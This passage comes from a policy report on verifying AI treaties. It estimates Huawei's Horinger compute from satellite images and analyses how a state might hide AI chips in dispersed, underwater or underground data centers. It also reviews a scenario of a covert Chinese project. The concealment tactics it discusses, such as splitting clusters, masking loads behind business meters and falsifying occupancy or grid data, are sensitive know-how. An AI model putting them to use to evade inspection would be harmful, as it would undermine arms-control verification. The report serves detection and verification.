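| Buildings running | 216 − 46 | 170 MW | Start dates known to within 2 to 4 months |
| Number of chips | 170 MW ÷ 1.5 kW | About 113,000 | Chip types inferred from sales |
| H100-equivalents | 105,000 × 0.76, plus a little for 8,000 older chips | 81,000 | 36,000 to 141,000 (90 percent range) |
| Share of Colossus 2 | 81,000 ÷ 1,112,000 | 7.3 percent | About 3 to 13 percent |

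The last range doesn't account for uncertainty in the figure for Colossus 2. Horinger is clearly much smaller than Colossus 2, but the 7 percent is a rough estimate and is already out of date. The study used a figure for Colossus 2 that matches the 1,112,000 H100-equivalents in an older version of Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI has since raised that figure to 1,475,000, which lowers the estimate to 5.5 percent.

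Cottier and Bye checked their estimate against Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so their estimate would put about 11 percent of them at Horinger. This check would have exposed a very large error, such as an estimate of more chips at one campus than Huawei had made, but an estimate twice or half as high would also have passed.

Horinger looks larger when measured by electrical power. Its 170 megawatts were 18 percent of the 946 megawatts then listed for Colossus 2. The campus needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly two and a half times as much as Colossus 2.

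### What would remain without the documents

Some of the study's conclusions would survive if Huawei and the local government had published nothing, and others would not.

| Conclusion | Evidence from images | Evidence from documents |
|---|---|---|
| Construction began in October 2023 | Cleared land | Official ceremony |
| Four buildings could power 286 MW | Cooling units | None |
| Three of the four are running | Turning fans, vapor, parked cars | Local government notice about Building 2 |
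| The campus is largely for AI | Dense cooling | Huawei's descriptions of its servers |
| About 76 percent of racks are in use | None | Reported rate for the whole area |
| The chips are mostly the Ascend 910C | None | Sales estimates and Huawei's disclosures |

Huawei's documents describe "hypernode" servers, which the company designed mainly to train and run large AI models. These are probably CloudMatrix 384 systems, each of which has 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The 105,000 chips at Horinger would make up about 270 such systems.

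The biggest loss would be the chip type. Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, shows how much estimates of computing power depend on it. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 169 megawatts of IT power there, almost exactly as much as at Horinger. But it lists only about 32,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes Alibaba uses the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under American export controls.

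Without the reported occupancy rate, an analyst might assume that the three running buildings at Horinger were full and estimate their power at about 224 megawatts. That would mean about 42,000 H100-equivalents at Zhangbei's ratio of computing capacity to power, or about 263,000 at Colossus 2's. The two estimates differ by a factor of six, before allowing for error in the cooling model.

The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought the number of chips, their type and their power consumption would all be hard to determine. The Horinger study supports them on the type of chip. They were probably too pessimistic about power, since cooling equipment gives at least a usable estimate of capacity.

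False documents could be worse than none, because a state could publish a low occupancy rate to make its computing power look smaller. With a rate of 50 percent instead of 76, the same images of Horinger would lead to an estimate of about 53,000 H100-equivalents. Keyholders could guard against this by calculating an upper limit from the images alone and treating any lower figure as a claim for inspectors to check.

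If an agreement banned undeclared AI chips, dense cooling on an undeclared building would be reason enough to ask for an inspection, whatever the type of chip.

### What the buildings are doing

Epoch AI estimates that data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. For Horinger's running buildings, that would be about 100 to 135 megawatts.

Images sometimes show that equipment is idle. At Zhangbei in December 2025, some chillers appeared to have snow in their fan openings, which warm air from a running unit would have melted. At Lake Mariner, a site in New York State, the operator had expected to finish the second AI building in March 2026, and Epoch AI listed it as running from the end of that month. But according to a note in Globaia's copy of the data, a drone video from May 8 showed no fans turning. Completed cooling equipment is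 therefore weaker evidence of a working cluster than moving fans or hot exhaust, which thermal cameras recorded at Memphis.

Even moving fans show only that something inside needs cooling, not what the chips are doing. Ownership can be just as hard to determine. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers another site in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Horinger. Epoch AI says only that the chips there "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.

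American sites have the same problem, since AI companies often rent computing power under secret agreements. A state could take over part of a commercial data center for a secret project without changing the outside of the building. Satellite images would help little, so keyholders would have to rely on inspections, staff or customer records.

### How much of China is on the map

Epoch AI's database opened in 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 86 sites with 44 percent of capacity in September 2026. The database has since grown to 99 sites, and Epoch AI estimated on December 3 that they held 46 percent. The 90 percent range for that estimate is 30 to 79 percent, so more than two-thirds of the world's capacity could be outside the database.

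Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out* counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 in September, and attributes the low count to the limits of open sources. By November, Epoch AI had published entries for at least four Chinese sites: Horinger, Zhangbei, the VNET site and another Huawei campus at Wuhu.

Horinger, Zhangbei and the VNET site together hold about 236,000 H100-equivalents. If Wuhu is about as large as Horinger, the four sites hold about 320,000. Epoch AI's smuggling study implied that China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, so the four sites would account for about 16 percent of that total and a smaller share of China's present total.

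Other surveys cover more sites in less detail. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large and very large data centers, 60 "intelligent computing centers" and 14 national supercomputing centers in 2023. Strider surveyed AI data centers that Chinese organizations had built or announced by mid-2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers about 500 systems worldwide. All of these surveys depend heavily on public information, so a covert site would probably be missing from them unless its builders gave it a cover story.

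A cover story might work well, because analysts would have hundreds of large data centers to check. Cooling density could rule out many of them, as it did for Horinger's North zone, but it would not distinguish a secret AI cluster from a legal one.

### Why finding a site is harder

Epoch AI needed only seven high-resolution images to follow Horinger because it already knew where to look. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inner Mongolia covers nearly 1.2 million square kilometers, so photographing all of it once would cost almost $18 million even at the lowest price. A government could afford that, but it would also need people or software to examine the images and would have to repeat the survey to detect new construction.

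Free satellite images could narrow the search to recently cleared land, but that would still leave many candidates in a region building so quickly. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) cites a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data center projects in a single industrial zone at Ulanqab. Cottier and Bye searched China's major hubs and examined several of the largest candidates in depth. Searching the hubs is a sensible way to find the biggest commercial sites, but a state hiding a data center could build it elsewhere, or put it in a busy hub under a commercial tenant's name.

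Changes in design could also make sites harder to recognize. At Ulanqab, Tan and colleagues visited Galaxy, a campus with plans for 800 megawatts of IT power and a cooling system without central chillers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of its AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. A state might accept the extra cost or lower density to make a building look like a warehouse.

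Searchers may also have little time. Galaxy's builders delivered its first 120 megawatts within a year. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the first groundwork and the first running building, but for most of that time an analyst without the official announcements would have seen cleared land and then large, plain buildings. The analyst could not have been confident of their purpose until the cooling equipment was in place. The image from February 24, 2025, is the earliest in Epoch AI's timeline that shows a finished AI building.

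| Case | First trace | Confident identification | Completion | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI building, from images alone | October 8, 2023, land clearing | About February 24, 2025 | June 11, 2025 at the latest | About 3½ months |
| Three AI buildings, from images alone | As above | About February 24, 2025 | August 18, 2026 at the latest | About 18 months |
| Three AI buildings, from Epoch AI's published measurement | As above | November 6, 2026 at the latest | August 18, 2026 at the latest | None, up to several months late |

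## Small, dispersed, underwater and underground data centers

Huawei's Horinger campus was easy to measure because it was large, had dense cooling equipment and stood in a region the government had promoted for data centers. A state hiding its chips could use smaller buildings, divide the chips among many sites, or put them underwater or underground. Researchers have tried to work out how small or well hidden a data center must be to escape detection, but most of the published evidence on size comes from a single test.

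### A classifier and four small data centers

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, released a classifier that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, though there were only four, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

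The classifier might start to fail anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, because the sample had no sites in that range. Four sites are also too few to measure a failure rate. A classifier that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses the same figure but cites Koopmanschap and Barten for it, so it does not add independent support.

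A national search would also depend on how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give that rate or the total number of sites in the sample. A small sample could not establish the rate precisely enough. Even if a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* ordinary buildings, we can be 95 percent confident only that its false alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. The table applies this rule to the roughly 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States.

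| False alarm rate | False alarms in 5.9 million buildings | Ordinary buildings to test, without a mistake, to show the rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 59,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,900 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 590 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 59 | 300,000 |

Even with a perfect score on 300 ordinary buildings, a detector could therefore still raise 59,000 false alarms. Checking each flagged image for ten minutes would take one analyst about five years, which an intelligence service could manage. But checking helps only if the image shows something that distinguishes a data center from an ordinary building, and images of small sites often don't.

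### Cooling and power at four sizes

Epoch AI identified Horinger's AI buildings by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this clue fades as a data center shrinks.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Typical cooling equipment | What it could be mistaken for | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Roughly ten times the equipment below | Heavy industry, large commercial data centers | Difficult to hide, but possible |
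| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Tall arrays of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, other data centers | Searchers could miss it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Searchers would probably miss it |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A few outdoor air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building | No distinctive exterior to hide |

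A cluster of the 10,000 size needs a building of only 2,000 square meters. The kind of cooling tower used at that size makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and it looks out of place beside such a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. But that 3 percent is still about 175,000 buildings. Some ordinary buildings have small towers on the roof, so analysts would have to judge the size of the equipment as well as its presence.

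A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents uses chillers, long boxes that also appear on about 3 percent of American commercial buildings. Those buildings are large and contain 19 percent of commercial floor space. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its air-conditioning units resemble those on 43 percent of commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also capture only the exterior, and a state can close its airspace to them.

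Power records are also less useful for detecting smaller data centers. A steady load of 1 megawatt could be a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange. Koopmanschap and Barten say the United States has millions of comparable customers at 100 kilowatts.

Parshall's figures suggest that this is too pessimistic if the searcher has good meter data. He finds that only about 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, and estimates that about 235,000 commercial and industrial sites average more than about 130 kilowatts. Most of these sites use less power at night, while an AI cluster runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly average above 90 percent of their peak. If the same share held for the 235,000 larger sites, fewer than 2,000 would have such a flat load. The sample was not representative,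 but almost no buildings had such a flat load in a model of the whole American building stock.

Concealment changes the result most for large data centers, because small ones are already hard to recognize. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searchers to find most unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000. An owner can disguise the building, and can generate power on site to keep its electricity use out of the utility's records. If governments encourage data centers to supply their own power, private generators will become less suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten say they have not studied deliberate concealment in depth, so their conclusions about it are less certain than those about ordinary sites.

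These sizes assume efficient chips. With chips like those at Horinger, a cluster would reach 10 megawatts with fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents.

### Twenty clusters instead of one

Even if searchers could find every data center above 10 megawatts, a state could build several smaller ones and use them together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, which a state could spread across 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. They think a government trying to break an agreement would accept this even if it cost 30 percent more than using one site.

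In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so builders put them close together. In *distributed training*, each site trains its own complete copy of the model for a number of steps, then exchanges updates with the others. By the time Scher and Thiergart wrote, Google had trained a Gemini model across several data centers, although these had very fast connections. Parshall used a simulator to estimate how much efficiency is lost when training is spread across many small sites. The loss was usually minor, but rose sharply when there were many sites with little memory and slow connections. Nobody has published a measurement of this loss for the largest models.

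Scher and Thiergart estimate that a 5,000-chip site would need about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. They think a site this small would not stand out through energy monitoring, which Wasil and colleagues had listed as one way to find secret data centers. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that about 500 existing data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so any of these could supply enough power. Power use would also become less revealing as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite Epoch AI's estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing capacity would need only 2.3 megawatts two years later.

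The 6-megawatt figure leaves out most of the cooling. Each site would draw about 9 megawatts if it used 1.8 kilowatts per H100, as estimated for Colossus. That is close to the size at which Clymer's classifier worked. The chance of satellites finding the 20 sites would depend on small differences in efficiency and on how well the owner disguised the sites.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that keyholders should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory onward. More than 80 percent of data center power is used for work other than AI, so inspecting every data center would waste effort and could expose sensitive government computers. By contrast, fewer than 20 fabs make AI chips. Searching for data centers would still be useful, but they expect it to be less reliable than tracking chips.

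This is a good argument for an agreement that covers every fab, but chip accounting misses chips made on a secret production line. Scher and Thiergart say a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with". Once a state has secret chips, keyholders have to look for the buildings that house them, even if the search is unreliable.

### What dispersal costs

Using more sites makes each one harder to recognize but gives outsiders more chances to find one. Parshall calculates how many random inspections it would take to find one, considering clusters as small as 16 H100s, the limit for unregistered chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. With cooling, a cluster of that size draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as roughly 20 American households.

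A cluster with its own electricity meter would be easy to spot because its power use is steady. An evader could hide it behind a larger business's meter. Parshall assumes that the business must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, or the increase would be obvious. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to host 16 chips, but fewer than 1,000 could host 2,048.

The next table shows how many sites a secret training run would need to finish within two years, and how many random inspections a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those sites. A run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 20,000 H100s, and a run of 10²⁶ would need about 2,000.

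| Chips per site | Sites for 10²⁶ operations | Inspections a year | Sites for 10²⁷ operations | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 131 | 2,649 | 1,313 | 267 |
| 128 | 18 | 1,627 | 174 | 181 |
| 2,048 | 1 | 329 | 12 | 77 |

The top left case shows how this works. With 131 clusters among 235,000 possible hosts, one random visit has a 0.056 percent chance of finding a cluster. The chance that 5,300 visits over two years would all miss is:

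(1 − 131/235,000)^5,300 ≈ 0.05

American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so 2,649 is feasible. At that pace, inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding a cluster within about five and a half months.

Random inspections could also work in Scher and Thiergart's example of 20 hidden clusters with 5,000 chips each. Each cluster would draw about 8 megawatts on Parshall's assumptions, so its host facility would have to use at least 40 megawatts. If a country had 1,000 facilities that large, which is more than Parshall's figures imply for the United States, about 140 random visits would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster. Finding one would not reveal where the other 19 were, but it would give inspectors proof of a violation and people to question.

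Smaller secret projects are harder to find by chance. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 clusters of 16 chips, and finding one of them would take about 24,000 inspections a year. If small clusters can hide in much larger businesses than Parshall first assumes, the number of inspections needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations would also rise, from 2,649 to about 6,700 a year.

The estimates assume that inspectors always recognize a cluster when they visit its site. If they recognized only half the clusters they visited, they would need about twice as many visits. More importantly, Parshall has in mind a private group hiding from its own government, which has trustworthy grid data. A state hiding from foreigners could falsify that data or put its clusters on military bases that an agreement exempts from inspection.

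Keyholders may be able to make their own list of possible hosts for large clusters, because a factory that uses 40 megawatts usually has a substation, and often large buildings, that satellites can see. The list would have to include declared data centers, which Parshall leaves out because he assumes inspectors already monitor them. Baker and colleagues suggest copying an IAEA practice in which inspectors compare a building with its design documents. This could reveal hidden rooms, and power measurements could show whether electricity was going somewhere undeclared.

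Utilities have found many small hidden loads before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that they used some 4,000 sites drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts each, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the power recorded by its customers' meters, and eventually cut annual theft by more than 80 percent. But this comparison detects stolen electricity, so it would miss a cluster whose electricity was recorded by a business's meter and paid for.

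Dispersal also requires more people and equipment. Parshall expects about one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips. At that rate, 100,000 chips spread evenly across 20 sites would need about 17 repairs a day, or slightly less than one per site, which a few technicians at each site could handle. Each site would also need electricians, building staff and an internet connection, and the orders for servers and cooling equipment would pass through more suppliers. Baker and colleagues note that suppliers' records could help reveal hidden data centers, because these need many specialized components besides chips.

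Koopmanschap and Barten expect little from intercepting communications, because a training run's distinctive traffic stays inside the data center. Distributed training has to send some of that traffic between sites, which might provide another clue. But the training updates could still pass for ordinary encrypted business traffic, especially on a network that the state controls.

A government can impose secrecy on its staff and tell most of them a cover story, so extra staff are less of a risk for it than for a private group. They are still a reason to prefer a few medium-sized sites to thousands of tiny ones. A project with 100,000 chips in groups of 16 would need 6,250 sites. If these were among Parshall's 235,000 hosts, just over 100 visits to randomly chosen hosts would probably find at least one.

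### On the seabed

An underwater data center has no visible building, and it needs no cooling towers because the surrounding water carries away the heat. Engineers seal the servers in steel pods, lower the pods to the seabed and run a cable to shore for power and data. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser examine whether a state could train a large model underwater without being noticed.

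Existing underwater projects are small. Microsoft kept a pod with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial pods off Hainan. Its partly submerged facility near Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts, or up to 200 with denser hardware. That is more than 600 times the power of Microsoft's pod. If future pods could use 2 megawatts each, as they assume, a state would need 75 to 100 of them, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Undersea cables already carry far more power than this, and cooling would be easier than on land.

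Maintenance would be much harder in a sealed underwater pod. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Software can deal with many of them, but technicians often have to reconnect a cable or clean an optical part by hand, and they can't reach the equipment in a pod until a ship raises it. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers in Microsoft's pod failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but the pod contained no AI chips and none of the dense optical links that connect them. A state could install spare parts and extra connections in advance, but this would take a lot of money and time.

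Once the pods were running, their heat would be difficult to see from space. The rise in water temperature depends on how much water flows past:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

A current of 0.17 meters a second would limit the warming from a 200-megawatt site to 0.3°C, assuming the site is 100 meters wide and its heat mixes through 10 meters of water. That is within the natural variation of sea surface temperature, and coastal currents are usually faster, so the warming would usually be smaller. Nearly still water would hide a site poorly. In a lake or sheltered inlet, a 150-megawatt site could warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when less of the water mixes.

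Thermal satellites also have trouble measuring such small temperature differences. The older ones have pixels about 100 meters wide. HotSat-2 takes much sharper images, but not in the infrared bands scientists use to measure absolute sea temperature.

Listening would work slightly better. The pods' transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick this up from about 5 to 20 kilometers away. A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from its coast, so foreign searchers would probably have to place the microphones inside them. The microphones might also pick up ships, pumping stations and wind farms at the same frequencies. A single offshore wind turbine is louder than the whole data center is estimated to be. To confirm a suspicion, searchers would need a sonar image of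 the seabed, and a watchful state could notice the underwater vehicle taking it.

Shipyards and cable-laying ships are better places to look for signs of an underwater data center. About 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the same yards have the skills to make large pressure-resistant pods. Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 yards worldwide could build such pods. Around 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. Commercial ships broadcast their positions. If one turns off its transmitter, radar satellites can still detect it, as investigations of illegal fishing and sanctions violations have shown.

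False alarms are manageable because there are few ships to watch. An analyst can follow 30 cable ships individually and investigate why one spent a week at a place with no declared wind farm or island to connect. Such a visit could provide some warning before the cluster started running. Later visits by repair ships would give searchers more chances to detect it.

A state might lay the cable before an agreement began, or alongside a real offshore project. The list of yards could also grow if companies start mass-producing pods. Even so, Teague and colleagues are probably right that underwater sites are an unlikely choice. Putting a data center underwater to avoid satellites would create severe maintenance problems, and the state would still depend on ships that satellites can track.

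### Under a mountain

Technicians can walk into an underground data center, which removes the main difficulty of putting one underwater. Teague and colleagues consider mines and excavated halls more practical than underwater sites for hiding a cluster, and disguised industrial buildings more practical still. They don't analyze underground sites in detail, and there is no publicly known test of how well outsiders can find one that holds AI chips. The best evidence is indirect and comes from Iran's buried plants and the physical needs of a large cluster.

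Excavation is visible from above. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 20,000 square meters, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 2,000 square meters for 10,000. If the halls were 6 meters high, workers would have to remove 120,000 cubic meters of rock, not counting corridors and cooling rooms. Breaking the rock would increase its volume by perhaps half, so it would fill about 12,000 trucks carrying 15 cubic meters each. Satellites can see a pile that large, but mines, railway tunnels and military bunkers produce similar ones. A state could also use existing tunnels, as Iran apparently did at Fordow.

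A cluster inside a mountain is harder to hide once it is running, because its heat has to get out. To remove 10 megawatts of heat with air that warms by 15°C, fans would have to move about 550 cubic meters a second, which is comparable to the ventilation of a large working mine. There would be no obvious reason to ventilate a closed mine or a storage tunnel that much, and the warm exhaust might show up in thermal images, especially in winter.

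Cooling with water takes much less space than cooling with air. About a quarter of a cubic meter of water per second, warming by 10°C, would carry the same 10 megawatts. The water would still have to release that heat through cooling towers on the surface or into a river or lake, so searchers could look for pipes and warm water some distance from the entrance.

Electricity is the other constraint. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 100 megawatts or more, so the site would need either a high-voltage line running to it or generators with fuel and an exhaust. Scher and Thiergart note that naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts, and that the United States has at least 100 of them. They think a state could covertly supply hundreds of megawatts, though not easily. A reactor would remove the need for a power line, but it would add even more heat and require specialist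 staff.

Sensors on the ground can detect vibrations from fans and compressors inside a tunnel. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them especially useful for underground sites, but only to confirm a suspicion, because someone has to place them nearby. The owner can also reduce the vibrations with dampers.

Excavation could give years of warning but is weak evidence of a site's purpose. Cooling equipment and a large power supply are stronger evidence, and workers have to install them before the chips can run.

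### Beijing Military City

Excavation alone is weak evidence of what is being built, as a construction site near Beijing shows. SAN's *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* describes a Financial Times report from January 2025 on a site of about 1,500 acres (6 square kilometers) southwest of the city. Intelligence officers believed it could be a command bunker for a nuclear war. Satellite images showed large-scale excavation and more than 100 cranes, according to SOFX's *China Building Massive Military City Command Center* (2025).

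*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that the complex could also hide a data center for developing artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. This is the personal opinion of Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He argues that the site has enough space, a military base would justify heavy security, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. He also thinks a state would prefer one enormous campus because distance between sites slows training.

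Nobody has shown that the site has an AI facility. Webster found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, in what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review.

His observations do little to distinguish a data center from a bunker. A wartime command center would also be large, heavily guarded and partly underground, and many bases are near water. His argument for a single campus has weakened as distributed training has improved. He adds that China would hide the evidence if it were committed to a secret program. That is reasonable, but it means finding nothing hardly counts against his theory. American analysts had the same difficulty with Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

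Better evidence would be a power supply or cooling system far larger than a command center needs. A bunker has its own generators, ventilation and computers, so analysts would first have to estimate how much power and cooling is normal. Hundreds of megawatts would be hard to explain. Under an agreement, China might refuse to let foreign inspectors tour a wartime bunker but allow them to measure the electricity and cooling water entering the site. Those measurements could rule out a very large cluster without revealing the bunker's layout, if inspectors could also check for generators inside.

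## The AI 2040 estimate of how much a covert project could hide

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026 on a website called AI 2040, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) and delay it until 2040. Its six authors recommend this policy without predicting that governments will adopt it, but they try to predict what would happen if governments did. Either side might cheat, so a supplement called *Covert AI Projects* estimates how much computing power China could hide.

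Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the agreement in three steps. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into data centers that both can audit. This is a form of governed compute, though it depends more on auditors and guarded buildings than on locks inside the chips.

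### What the estimate covers

The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both China's diversion and the United States' execution of Plan A's policies are competent. On those assumptions, China could have between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity hidden when the deal begins, without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". This is an 80 percent interval, which leaves an estimated one in five chance that the true figure is outside it.

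The early start helps the cheater because nobody has to declare anything before the deal begins. A company can move chips between warehouses or lose track of a shipment without breaking any agreement. Once the deal begins, the cheater would have to secretly remove the same chips from an audited site.

Even a small percentage is many chips, because the world in the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The AI Futures Project gave that figure when answering readers' questions below its announcement. The table uses it to convert between shares and chips.

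| Figure | What it describes | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement's 80 percent interval | Compute diverted without unambiguous evidence | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1 to 1.4 percent |
| Supplement's median | Compute diverted, before allowing for detection | About 1.5 million | About 0.75 percent |
| One branch of the scenario | A Chinese covert project | About 500,000 | About 0.25 percent |
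| Astral Codex Ten's figure | Chips that the two countries fail to trace | About 3 million | 1.5 percent |

Even the low end of the supplement's interval is twice the 100,000-chip cluster that researchers treat as a large hidden data center. The median is more than twice Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. Astral Codex Ten's 1.5 percent is just above the top of the interval, so it is better read as a bad case than the expected one.

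A project of 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw more than 500 megawatts with today's best chips. The scenario puts the project beneath a hydroelectric dam, which would deal with several of the problems of an underground site. A dam has its own power station and plenty of cooling water, and its output already varies with the river. To detect the diverted power, analysts would have to compare the water passing through the turbines with the electricity reaching the grid, and the state could falsify the electricity figure.

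Astral Codex Ten argues that most existing chips would be fairly easy to find because they are in enormous data centers. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Epoch AI has begun the same chip accounting from public sources, but both governments could also order companies to disclose their records. This accounting would be least reliable for chips made in China, because a government planning to cheat could have its fabs understate their output during the year before the deal.

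### What a secret fab would add

The supplement's interval covers only the chips a state holds when the deal begins, not any that a secret fab might make afterwards. Plan A relies on auditors in the chip factories to prevent such production, and Astral Codex Ten calls control of the chip supply "easy" because so few companies can design or make AI chips.

That is too confident about hidden production lines. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state kept four immersion lithography machines out of its declaration, enough for about 10,000 wafers a month on the assumptions used earlier for ASML's machines. Suppose also that each wafer yields 30 working dies for Huawei's Ascend 910C, which uses two dies per chip and has about 0.76 of an H100's performance:

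10,000 × 30 ÷ 2 × 0.76 = 114,000 H100-equivalents a month

This line would match the 500,000 in the scenario's branch in under five months, and the median of 1.5 million in 13 months. But besides the four machines, it would need all the other equipment in a fab, and memory and packaging for 150,000 chips a month. Huawei has struggled to get enough high-bandwidth memory even without hiding. So the estimate of diverted chips is a safe guide to the size of a covert project only if inspectors can count machines and memory as carefully as finished chips.

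### How long the hidden project would take

One reader calculated that the covert project in the scenario's branch would not reach superintelligence until about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years for work that an open race would finish in about one. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress, and that the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while open AI research has roughly 100 million.

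*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a follow-up post by a co-author of the scenario, estimates the size of this effect. Larsen expects that with a tenth of the computing power, an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would run about 6 times slower. His 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8.

A rough extrapolation shows how much depends on the amount hidden. Say that a leading developer in an open race would have 20 million H100-equivalents. A covert project with 500,000 would have a fortieth of that. If every tenfold reduction slows progress by a factor of 6, the slowdown is:

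6^(log₁₀ 40) ≈ 18

Work that takes the developer a year would take the covert project about 18 years, or 7 to 28 across Larsen's interval. If the state diverted three times as many chips, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the central figure would fall to between 7 and 8 years, and the project could finish before 2040 instead of long after. These figures apply Larsen's estimate well outside the tenfold change he gave it for, and the agreement's success shouldn't rest on them.

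Old chips also fail. A commenter who believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use pointed out that this would badly hurt a project with no new supply. The failure rate is uncertain, but at an illustrative 10 percent a year, a stock of 1.5 million chips would shrink to about 520,000 after ten years. Another commenter expected hidden stocks to shrink also because officials change, someone decides to talk, and it becomes tempting to sell chips to a buy-back program. Meanwhile, intelligence agencies would gather more evidence each year. A secret fab would let the cheater replace failed chips, but it would make the other problems worse because many more people would know the secret.

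The AI Futures Project thinks others would very probably detect a covert project of 500,000 H100-equivalents after it had started, though it is less sure of this than of its later safeguards. By 2040, the scenario's governments are confident that no such project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors. The AI Futures Project estimates that such lie detectors are about two-thirds likely in a world like the scenario's. It says Plan A would be a good idea even without them, but governments would then need other grounds for confidence that no covert project exists.

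A first trace could appear in 2028, when the diversion begins. If outsiders identified the project by 2040 and it was completed in 2044, they would have at least four years of warning. That is longer than in most of the real cases, and it results from the assumption that the hidden project is slow.

### What the authors and their critics dispute

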